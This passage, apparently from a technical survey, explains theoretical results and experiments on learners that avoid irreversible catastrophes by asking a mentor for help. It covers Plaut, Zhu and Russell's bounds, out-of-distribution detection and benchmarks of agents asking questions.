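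The regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's:

Regret(T) = Π μ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − Π μ(xₜ, aₜ), with both products running over rounds 1 to T.

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal for this problem. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner's losses over T rounds add up to the square root of T, which is sublinear. Over a million rounds, the losses total 1,000, or 0.001 per round, but a learner with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has about an e^(−1000) chance of surviving all of them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. They also require the number of questions to be sublinear, so that the learner gradually stops needing the mentor.

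Total loss can be smaller in a longer run because a learner that expects more rounds can be more careful from the start. If its total loss over T rounds is T^(−1/4), for example, it loses 0.18 in a run of 1,000 rounds and 0.03 in a run of a million. Within a single run, the total can't shrink, at least if the mentor is optimal, because no round makes up for an earlier loss.

A short lemma in the 2024 paper makes it possible to add up losses instead of multiplying payoffs, which is harder. If the mentor's payoff is at least as high as the learner's in every round, the gap between the products of their payoffs is at most the gap between the sums. For example, if the mentor's payoffs are 1 and 1 and the learner's are 0.9 and 0.8, the products differ by 0.28 and the sums by 0.3. A bound on the total loss therefore also bounds the extra risk of catastrophe.

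Low regret does not make a learner safe if its mentor is dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

The model also leaves out learning from near misses, which Plaut and colleagues suggest as a topic for later work. Someone who survives a bad case of food poisoning will probably be more careful about food afterwards, but the learner here can't learn this way because it sees no payoffs.

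### Why occasional questions are not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, any learner that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe, the payoffs satisfy local generalization, and the learner knows L and the whole sequence of contexts in advance.

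The proof divides the range of contexts from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action's payoff is 1 throughout the section. The other action's payoff is 1 at both edges but falls steadily to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both payoffs are 1 at every edge, they never jump, and an answer in one section is no evidence about the next.

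Suppose L = 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the learner asks only 100 questions in a million rounds. At least 9,900 sections contain no question, so the learner can only guess there. A wrong guess loses L/(4f) on average, or 1 in 40,000. Half of the guesses are wrong, so the losses add up to about 1,000,000/80,000 = 12.5. The learner's chance of survival is therefore about e^(−12.5), or 1 in 270,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

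The construction needs too many sections for the learner to ask once in each, as it could with only 50, but few enough to keep the dips deep. With a million sections, the dips would be so shallow that guessing would succeed about 88% of the time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell set the number of sections to roughly the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of rounds, which gives 10,000 here. If the number of questions grows as the cube root of the number of rounds, a learner with a billion rounds has 1,000 questions and a million sections, and its survival chance falls to about e^(−125).

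The theorem is about the long run, so it is less informative about a fixed horizon. With 10,000 questions in a million rounds, the same construction has 100,000 sections, and the learner still has about a one-in-three chance of survival.

The learner fails in this example because the mentor's policy is so complicated. The safe action can change thousands of times across the range without any pattern. A class that contains all such policies has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit as the horizon grows.

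### Why a simple mentor is not enough either

Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that a simple mentor policy isn't enough to make safety possible without local generalization. Their example uses policies that take one action inside a single interval and the other action everywhere else. This class would be easy to learn if the learner saw the right action after every round, because it has a VC dimension of 2 and the contexts are uniformly random.

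Suppose the interval is one of 10,000 equal sections, chosen at random, and that any action other than the mentor's is immediately fatal. With 100 questions, the learner has at most a 1% chance of finding the interval. About 100 of a million contexts will fall inside it, so a learner that hasn't found it and always takes the usual action will almost certainly die there. Trying the unusual action in a section it hasn't asked about is no safer, because that action is fatal in all but one of those sections. The learner's chance of survival is therefore about 1%.

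Local generalization fails here because the payoffs jump at the interval's edge, so no L is large enough. In the previous example, the learner could have safely copied an answer from a nearby context in the same section, but there were too many sections to ask about.

The result doesn't apply to every simple class. Suppose one of the clinic's 16 candidate measures always gives the right answer. If the clinic asks the radiologist whenever the remaining candidates disagree, each answer eliminates at least one of them, so the clinic asks at most 15 times and never makes a mistake, however harmful a mistake would be. The same method fails for intervals because there are infinitely many. No matter how many times the learner has asked, if every answer has been the usual action, a tiny interval around the next context is still possible, so the learner would have to ask again.

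### Asking when a context is unfamiliar

If the mentor's policy is learnable *and* local generalization holds, a learner can be safe with a sublinear number of questions. The algorithm in the later paper by Plaut and colleagues combines a default learner, which tries to predict the mentor's action without regard to danger, with the distance test that came up alongside the nearest-neighbour rule. In full, each round goes like this:

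1. A context arrives, and the default learner proposes an action.
2. The algorithm tosses a weighted coin that comes up heads with probability k/T. Heads means that the default learner will learn from this round.
3. The algorithm looks through its stored contexts for the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that context is more than ε away, or if there isn't one, the algorithm asks the mentor. It takes the mentor's action and stores it together with the context.
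5. Otherwise, the algorithm takes the proposed action.
6. If the coin came up heads, the default learner sees what the mentor would have done and updates. This costs another question unless the algorithm has already asked in step 4.

In Heaven or Hell, the store is empty in the first round, so the learner queries the mentor. If the mentor knows the way to Heaven, the learner gets there too.

The table shows a possible run at the clinic, with spot size rescaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05. The radiologist biopsies every spot above 0.50. The table leaves out the coin tosses.

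| Spot size | Proposed action | Distance to the nearest stored case with that action | Does the clinic ask? | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | wait | no such case | yes | wait |
| 0.46 | wait | 0.02 | no | wait |
| 0.47 | biopsy | no such case | yes | wait |
| 0.70 | wait | 0.22 | yes | biopsy |
| 0.72 | biopsy | 0.02 | no | biopsy |
| 0.51 | wait | 0.03 | no | wait |

The default learner makes bad proposals for the third, fourth and last spots. The distance test catches the first two but misses the last, where the radiologist would have taken a biopsy. But the radiologist chose to wait rather than biopsy a spot only 0.03 away, so by local generalization this mistake loses at most 0.03 × L.

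### Learning from paid answers

The proof for this algorithm has three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. It starts with ordinary online learning, where algorithms such as Halving and Hedge see the right action after every round. Because a mentor's time is limited, the default learner sees the right action only when the coin comes up heads, in about k of the T rounds, and ignores the other rounds.

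Because the coin picks rounds at random, the default learner's error rate in those rounds equals its overall error rate on average. If an algorithm makes at most M mistakes when it sees every answer, the version that pays for k answers in T rounds makes at most (T/k) × M mistakes on average. With 16 candidates, one of which is perfect, Halving makes at most 4 mistakes when it sees every answer. If the clinic pays for an answer in only 1% of rounds, a bad candidate can go undetected for about 100 times as long, and the limit rises to 400 mistakes on average.

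The argument works only if the sample is random, so the default learner updates on a question from step 4 only if the coin also comes up heads. Those questions are mostly about unusual contexts, and updating on all of them would distort its estimate of how well each policy does.

For infinite policy classes with smoothed contexts, Plaut and colleagues use Hedge on a finite cover as the default learner. Whenever the coin comes up heads, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by 1/e, or about 0.37. The mentor's policy belongs to the class, so the cover contains that policy or a very close match. Without such a policy, the default learner would make more mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues say the resulting bounds would be too weak for the last reduction.

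### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

Another reduction adds the distance test to turn a guarantee of few mistakes into a guarantee of few catastrophes. If the algorithm doesn't ask, the mentor chose the proposed action in some context within ε, so the transfer loss is at most Lε. The total loss is therefore at most Lε times the number of wrong proposals.

Limiting the total loss takes both the distance test and a default learner that makes few mistakes. Suppose there are a million rounds, one feature, L = 1 and ε = 0.001, and the default learner makes about 32 mistakes. Without the distance test, any of those mistakes could be fatal. With the test, each mistake loses at most 0.001, but a default learner that was always wrong could still lose up to 1,000 in total. With both, the total loss is at most 32 × 0.001, or about 0.03.

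The distance test must also not cause too many questions. Some arise because the proposal is wrong, which happens rarely. Others arise even though the proposal is right. Any two stored contexts that led to these questions and share an action must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the later one would have passed the test. In a bounded space with n features, only about 1/εⁿ contexts can be that far apart, so these questions eventually stop.

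For two actions, the guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the learner knows in advance.
- That class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, or it has a finite VC dimension d and the contexts are σ-smooth with σ above zero.
- Local generalization holds for some L, which the learner doesn't have to know.
- The learner can calculate distances between contexts exactly.
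- The learner knows the horizon T, though a standard trick removes this requirement.

Plaut and colleagues then set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), and prove the following bounds on the averages, up to constant factors:

total loss ≤ L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d ln T + 1/σ)

questions ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

Dⁿ is the average of the nth power of the largest distance between any two contexts in the run. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, an adversary may choose the contexts freely and the 1/σ terms disappear. With more than two actions, the learner can run one copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it, and the bounds grow accordingly.

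The next table gives only the powers of T for a million rounds, without constants, logarithms or the other factors.

| | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold ε | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Questions from the coin, k | 32,000 | 534,000 |
| Questions needed to cover the space, 1/εⁿ | 1,000 | 285,000 |
| Wrong proposals, T/k | 32 | 1.9 |
| Total loss | 0.03 | 0.53 |

As the horizon T grows, the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question falls at the same rate as the total loss, because both scale with the same power of T. With one feature, the learner asks in about 3% of rounds and adds a risk of about 3%. With ten features, it asks in more than half of all rounds and still has a loss of 0.53, which is a weak guarantee. Reducing that loss to 0.1 would require a horizon of 10²² rounds.

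The table omits factors that increase both the loss and the limit on questions. With d = 1 and σ = 1, the factor d ln T + 1/σ is about 15 at a million rounds, which raises the loss with one feature from 0.03 to nearly 0.5. If ten features each run from 0 to 1, Dⁿ can be as high as 100,000, which puts the limit on questions far above the number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded cases could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the mentor wouldn't have to cover the whole space one answer at a time.

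The 2024 paper gives an earlier version of the algorithm, which uses more questions but has a lower loss. For one feature, its powers of T work out to 100,000 questions and a loss of 0.01.

### A guarantee with its constants

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove a bound with explicit constants for their interval-splitting method, which works for contexts on a line. If the intervals start at width 1/g and the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K stretches with one action each, the method queries the mentor at most (D + 4)·g times and its loss is at most 2LKT/g².

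The radiologist's threshold divides the line into K = 2 stretches. With L = 1, D = 1, a million rounds and g = 20,000, the clinic asks at most 100,000 questions and adds at most 0.01 to the risk of catastrophe. Asking in as many as one round in ten is a lot, but the guarantee is still usable.

The result also holds when an adversary chooses every input. Such an adversary can make an ordinary learner err forever on thresholds by always showing the midpoint of the range where the threshold might lie. But these midpoints get closer and closer to the threshold and to one another, so by local generalization, mistakes there cause less and less loss. The adversary can force many mistakes but not much loss. Avoiding catastrophe with local generalization and a mentor is therefore sometimes easier than ordinary online learning, where every mistake counts the same.

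### From survival to a good outcome

A learner that avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little, like a car that never leaves the garage. The last reduction addresses this problem in a Markov decision process, where the next context depends on the present context and action, usually with some randomness. The process may contain states from which the learner cannot return, such as Hell, and the learner gets only one attempt.

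Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalization for what happens next. If the learner copies a mentor action from a context at distance d, the chance of ending up in any given set of next contexts changes by at most L·d. Roughly speaking, each mistake then has at most an Lε chance of pushing the learner off the mentor's path. In the one-feature example, 32 mistakes with a 0.001 chance each give about a 3% chance of ever leaving that path.

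A learner that leaves it might earn nothing for the rest of the run. The average loss is therefore at most about 3% of a million, or 32,000, plus a small amount for the mistakes themselves. That is about 0.03 per round, and it goes to zero as the horizon grows. In general, if the rewards satisfy local generalization as well, the regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on the total loss from the catastrophe problem. Without that condition, Plaut and colleagues still get a bound of the same order for their algorithm.

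The car in the garage doesn't contradict this. Staying put might avoid every crash in one particular world, but the theorem requires the learner to stay close to the mentor under *every* payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and one of those functions could penalise staying put when the mentor would drive. The learner never sees payoffs, so it behaves the same way whichever function applies, and a single run has to meet the requirement under all of them.

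This regret bound has the same power of T, (2n+1)/(2n+2), as a bound that Ortner and Ryabko proved in 2012 for infinitely many contexts when every error is recoverable. So the possibility of irreversible errors doesn't have to increase the power if the learner has a mentor.

### Finite lists of possibilities

Other researchers have dealt with irreversible mistakes without measuring distances between contexts. If there are only a few hundred contexts and they keep recurring, the learner can ask about each one and remember the answer. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a simple rule that allows only actions the mentor has already taken in exactly the same context. They object that in a complex world the same context hardly ever recurs, and that a previously safe action may be unsafe if the world has changed.

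Kosoy assumes finitely many contexts and actions, and a finite list of N hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves, one of which must be true. Her learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would have some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If not, it hands the decision to the mentor.

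This check works because Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. She also assumes that the mentor has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in every context. The learner can then do much better than its mentor and approach the best possible policy. In a world without traps, even a mentor who acts at random would be good enough. The learner in Plaut and colleagues' theorem has only the mentor's example to guide it, and the theorem guarantees its performance only relative to the mentor's.

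Kosoy's setting has no fixed horizon. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per round, so 1/(1 − γ) plays a similar role to T. When 1/(1 − γ) is a million, the powers in her bounds give an average regret of 0.03 and only about 32 requests for help. But her regret bound also includes a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, which puts the bound far above 1, the most that anyone could lose. The number of contexts doesn't appear directly in her theorem, although Plaut and colleagues write that her regret bound grows linearly with it.

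Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, also start from the fact that sublinear regret is impossible in general when a single bad action can trap the learner. They let the learner request extra information and study how much it needs, and when. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, this information comes from rollouts, which are sample runs from the present context, and the method needs no Bayesian beliefs. Its bounds depend on a number γ* that roughly describes how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, when the traps are most harmful, both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to T.

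### Pessimism about many possible worlds

Cohen and Hutter drop the assumption of finitely many contexts. Their learner has a countably infinite list of models of the world, each of which may depend on the entire history. It updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across the selected models.

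Suppose the learner gives four models probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A risky policy has a value of 0.9 in the first two models and 0 in the others, and a safe policy has a value of 0.6 in all four. The risky policy has the higher average value, 0.81 compared with 0.6. With β = 0.85, the learner considers only the first two models and chooses the risky policy. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third, where the risky policy has a value of 0, so it chooses the safe one.

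Such a learner would seldom explore, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. In each round, the learner draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of letting the mentor act goes to zero and that the value of the learner's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

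As Plaut and colleagues point out, this guarantee has the weakness described at the start of the section. It compares the learner with the mentor from the learner's current state, so a learner already in Hell could satisfy it. It also gives no rate, so the learner might need any number of rounds to catch up.

In a separate safety result, Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event from a chosen class, designers can set β high enough that the learner will probably never make the event happen for the first time. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it in advance. But the mentor may still cause it, and once it has happened, the guarantee no longer covers repeats.

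They also explain why the mentor should act instead of just watching for danger. A mentor might not recognise that an unfamiliar series of actions leads to disaster, even if it would never have taken those actions itself. For example, a cautious forager who eats only three familiar species is safe to imitate, but may be no better than anyone else at judging whether an unusual species that another person finds is safe to eat.

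| | Contexts | What the learner needs at the start | Source of help | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | finitely many | a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | a mentor who never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | average regret against the best policy goes to zero |
| Maillard and colleagues | finitely many | no Bayesian beliefs | sample runs from the present context | depends on how bad irreversible actions are |
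| Cohen and Hutter | unlimited | countable lists that include the true world and the true mentor | any mentor on the list | eventually at least the mentor's value from the learner's present position |
| Plaut and colleagues | unlimited | a learnable class of mentor policies and a suitable distance | any mentor in the class | average regret against the mentor's separate path goes to zero |

Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian methods mainly because updating beliefs over a realistic list of worlds is usually too hard to compute. Cohen and Hutter accept that their learner is idealised, and hope that approximations will preserve its safety in practice. A distance is much easier to work with, but finding a finite cover for the default learner also takes a lot of computation, and the distance has to reflect accurately which contexts are alike.

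Bayesian learners also face that last problem. Their models determine which past results count as evidence about a new context, so the list of models plays much of the role that a distance plays for Plaut and colleagues. If every model on the clinic's list ignores texture, the true model is missing and the guarantees no longer apply. The clinic could then become increasingly certain about small spots after seeing only smooth ones, and it would have no reason to ask about the first irregular one.

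## When familiarity is itself judged by a proxy

The algorithm in the last section asks for help when the nearest relevant stored case is too far away. If the learner measures that distance wrongly, it can fail to ask in an unfamiliar context. The guarantee does not cover this error, because the proof requires every distance to be exact in some encoding of the contexts under which local generalization holds.

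Plaut and colleagues' defence was that a learner needs only the distances, not the encoding itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell add that a suitable encoding only has to exist, and the learner need not know which one it is. They suggest that the score from an out-of-distribution detector, which flags contexts unlike those seen before, could serve as the distance.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, since an experienced radiologist may recognise a spot as unlike any earlier one without being able to list the features that set it apart. But the distances still have to match a suitable encoding, and the distance between two 3.0 mm spots with different textures is zero when measured with the clinic's ruler. Plaut and colleagues concede in their conclusion that relying on perfect distances is like requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody knows how to build. They leave a more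 realistic model of detection to later work.

### What an error in distance does to the guarantee

Neither paper calculates the effect of errors in the measured distances. The calculation below does, changing only one step of their proof. Suppose the true distance can exceed the measured distance by up to δ.

1. If the learner doesn't ask, the measured distance is at most ε.
2. The true distance is then at most ε + δ.
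3. By local generalization, a wrong proposal loses at most L(ε + δ), where the original proof has Lε.
4. The limit on the number of wrong proposals doesn't depend on the distances, so the total loss is at most that number times L(ε + δ).

In the earlier example with one feature, L = 1 and a million rounds, ε was 0.001 and the bound for about 32 wrong proposals was 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. With δ = 0.05, the bound becomes 32 × 0.051, or about 1.6. This is uninformative, because the risk of catastrophe can't exceed 1. Keeping the bound at 0.1 would require a δ of at most about 0.002.

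A longer horizon makes the problem worse:

| Rounds | Threshold ε | Wrong proposals | Bound with exact distances | Bound with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 5 |

The original guarantee improves with the horizon because the threshold shrinks faster than the number of wrong proposals grows. The measurement error doesn't shrink, so the bound grows with the number of wrong proposals. Asking the mentor more often slows this growth. If the coin came up heads in 250,000 of a million rounds instead of 32,000, there would be about 4 wrong proposals and the bound would be 0.2. But while δ stays fixed, no number of questions brings the bound to zero, because even a default learner that saw the mentor's answer after every round would make a few mistakes first, and each could lose up to 0.05.

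A learner that knew δ could subtract it from the threshold and recover the original guarantee, as long as δ was smaller than ε. With a million rounds, a δ of 0.05 is fifty times too large.

Overestimating distances makes the learner ask more questions but doesn't weaken the safety bound, because the true distance is still at most ε whenever the learner doesn't ask. If every measured distance is twice the true one, covering a space with n features takes 2ⁿ times as many questions, or about a thousand times as many for ten features. If the errors are larger than the threshold, the learner may have to ask in every round because no stored case looks close enough.

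The bound of 1.6 is for the worst case, in which every wrong proposal coincides with the largest possible error. If only 1% of them did, the bound on the average loss would be about 0.05. But wrong proposals and wrong distances can have the same cause. For example, a default learner that ignores texture will propose the wrong action for exactly the spots that the ruler places too close to a stored case. It will also make far more than 32 mistakes, because the radiologist's policy is no longer in its class of policies.

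δ is also not small when a feature is missing. Copying "wait" from the smooth 3.0 mm spot to the irregular 3.0 mm spot loses 0.5, so any encoding that satisfies local generalization with L = 1 must put them at least 0.5 apart. The ruler puts them at distance 0, which is off by at least 0.5.

### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector usually has to learn from familiar contexts alone, since its designers don't know what the unfamiliar ones will be like. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study when this is possible. Their detector sees random samples from a familiar distribution and then has to sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar contexts. They call detection learnable for a collection of such problems if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest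 achievable error on every problem as the sample grows.

No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar contexts in every possible problem. If familiar and unfamiliar contexts can look the same, the best decision about the ones they share depends on how common the unfamiliar ones will be, and the training sample contains no evidence about that. Ruling out this overlap is not enough in general. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, it makes detection learnable only if the number of possible contexts is finite. They get better results for narrower collections of problems, such as those where the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

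*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the requirement by letting the necessary sample size vary from problem to problem without limit. Even then, a lack of overlap is not enough, because any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of distributions. A new context might be unfamiliar, or it might be a familiar one that the sample missed. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this can happen in a collection with VC dimension 1, although a finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning from random examples.

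Detection becomes learnable in their relaxed sense if familiar and unfamiliar contexts are always more than a fixed distance τ apart. Their procedure considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the sample, and accepts a context only if none of those pairs would make it unfamiliar. With a gap of τ, the procedure in effect accepts any context within τ of a sampled one, which is much the same distance test that Plaut and colleagues use. Suppose the familiar contexts fill a range of width 1 and τ is 0.1. Once the sample includes a context from each tenth of the range, the detector accepts every familiar context. If the range could have any width, no sample size fixed in advance would be enough for every problem.

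This result supports testing for familiarity by distance only if a gap exists and the learner's distance reflects it. The clinic's records can't confirm either condition. If they list only size, smooth and irregular spots of the same size have no gap between them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better than the theory predicts because real and benchmark data have convenient properties of this kind.

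### Features that merge different contexts

Detectors for images seldom compare raw pixels. Many take a network trained to classify images and measure distances between its features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer. Others use the network's uncertainty about that answer. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither approach measures whether an image comes from a new distribution.

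In one demonstration, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. Recognising a cat among aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require knowing how cats differ from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped heavily. A standard detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

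If two images have identical features, no detector that relies only on those features can separate them. The clinic's ruler had the same defect because a person chose to measure only size, whereas here training discarded the difference because it didn't help with the task. In the calculation above, δ would be the whole true distance between the images.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much information such features lose in four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that real detectors don't have. The classifier still couldn't clearly separate the harder sets. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so the remaining error may be reducible, although they call it irreducible.

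Irrelevant features caused further errors. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images, the detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made the detector worse on others, so a designer would have to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

Uncertainty is unreliable in a different way. A network trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes the two animals. It can also be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous photograph. Li and colleagues examined remedies including larger models, more training data and training on examples of unfamiliar images, and argue that none solves the underlying problem.

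However, whether a learner should ask for help depends on whether the action it is about to take will still work, not on whether the context is new. A slightly blurred X-ray may be unlike anything in the training data and yet need the usual treatment. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that, on medical images, feature-based detectors were better at identifying unfamiliar inputs, while confidence-based detectors were better at predicting when the model would be wrong. The detector that is best at spotting new images could therefore be the worse choice for deciding when to call the radiologist.

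### Game-playing agents that ask for help

Plaut also worked on two experiments with trained agents. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) returned to CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin at the far right tend to run past it when it is elsewhere. The mentor was another agent trained with the coin in random places. The learner played 1,000 levels with misplaced coins, and whenever its signal for asking crossed a threshold, the mentor chose the action for that step. The researchers varied the threshold to compare signals at the same rate of asking.

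The first five signals tested were based on the learner's confidence in its next action, such as the probability of its preferred action or how evenly it spread probability across all actions. With every signal, the learner reached the coin more often than when it never asked for help, and no signal was significantly better than the others. But the learner asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, which was the unfamiliar part.

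The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. It barely improved on the confidence signals when applied to the screen image, but did clearly better when applied to the learner's internal features.

Yet asking at random, with the same probability at every step, beat all five confidence signals by a significant margin and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions help because many come early, before the learner has passed the coin. Suppose a level takes 100 steps and the learner can reach the coin during 10 of them. A learner that asks in a random 10% of steps has a 65% chance of getting help at least once during those 10 steps, while one that asks all ten of its questions at the wall gets help only after it has passed the coin.

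This is an advantage only when getting help at any one of several steps is enough. If a mistake at one particular step is fatal, a learner that asks for help at a random 10% of steps faces that step without help 90% of the time.

To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers used levels with misplaced coins to train policies that decide when to ask. This isn't realistic for most applications, but it shows what a good signal could achieve. Both policies below did far better than every other method.

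| What the asking policy could see | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The learner's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the screen asked for help when the coin appeared, while the one that saw only the learner's features asked near ledges, which is useful because many coins were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the features don't represent the coin at all. This fits the finding by Langosco and colleagues that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The evidence is indirect, though, because a rule about ledges may have been easier to learn. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the features would be a more direct test. If the coin is missing from the features, no signal based on them can reveal that it has moved.

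In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison across 19 environments (3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 robot tasks). The agents had trained on versions of these tasks that differed in, for example, maze size or block colour. At every step, the agent could give control to an expert or take it back. Its score was the reward it earned minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control, and the researchers combined the results for several penalty sizes.

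The agent had no access to the expert or the new tasks before the test, which made it hard to choose a threshold for asking. The researchers therefore simulated the test on the training tasks, with the fully trained agent as the expert and a partly trained one as the learner. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. This success may not carry over to every task, because the researchers excluded environments for which they couldn't create a suitable partly trained agent.

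In a comparison of 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, no method came first in more than 3 environments. Asking at random with a tuned probability again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence signals did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but Deep SVDD did better in the earlier CoinRun experiment. So neither kind of signal is a safe default, and a designer has to test both on the task in question.

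Better policies for deciding when to ask do exist, since training with access to the expert and the test conditions improved performance substantially in 10 environments. Such policies also did better in 15 environments when they could see the environment itself and not just the agent's internal features or action probabilities. As in CoinRun, an agent trained to act alone apparently doesn't keep all the information it needs to judge when to ask.

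### Language-model agents that can ask

An agent built on a language model can ask for missing information in words. If someone tells it to count the "quick" pit stops in a database of motor races without defining "quick", it can ask for a cut-off or use one that would be reasonable in similar tasks.

That example comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), which has 300 tasks, half database queries and half software repairs. Each task has three to five gaps, where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplies the missing information only if a question is about one of the gaps. The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts and the percentage of gaps the agent successfully asked about.

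| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases: solved with all information given | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 90.7 |
| Databases: solved when the agent had to ask | 5.3 | 17.3 | 35.3 | 39.3 |
| Databases: gaps asked about | 14.0 | 22.7 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| Software: solved with all information given | 67.3 | 67.3 | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| Software: solved when the agent had to ask | 2.0 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
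| Software: gaps asked about | 23.5 | 27.0 | 36.2 | 34.6 |

The low success rates partly reflect the benchmark's design, because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. If it had an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would close all four in 13% of attempts. The share of gaps an agent asks about is therefore a better measure of its judgement, but that share is also low, and no model reached 40% on software.

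The models went wrong in different ways. On databases, 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were relevant, so its main problem was asking too few. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about more of the gaps in software tasks, but only 26% of its questions there were relevant. All four models were available by April 2026, and newer ones may ask more or less often.

Many of the gaps don't appear until the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A detector that checked only whether the initial request looked familiar would probably miss most of the gaps too.

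Training can improve this. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for asking relevant questions and covering more of the gaps. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other.

Agents also differ in whether they ask at all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user and ran each 100 times on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the session and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. That may be too late if the agent has already taken an irreversible action.

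One obvious signal is a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), three models had to place pieces according to a helper's instructions, and some pieces were easy to confuse. When given images of the pieces, all three asked questions more often when their stated beliefs were spread over more possibilities. But this uncertainty predicted their wrong placements too weakly to work well as a trigger for questions. GPT-5 asked by far the most, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the study to show whether they chose the right moments.

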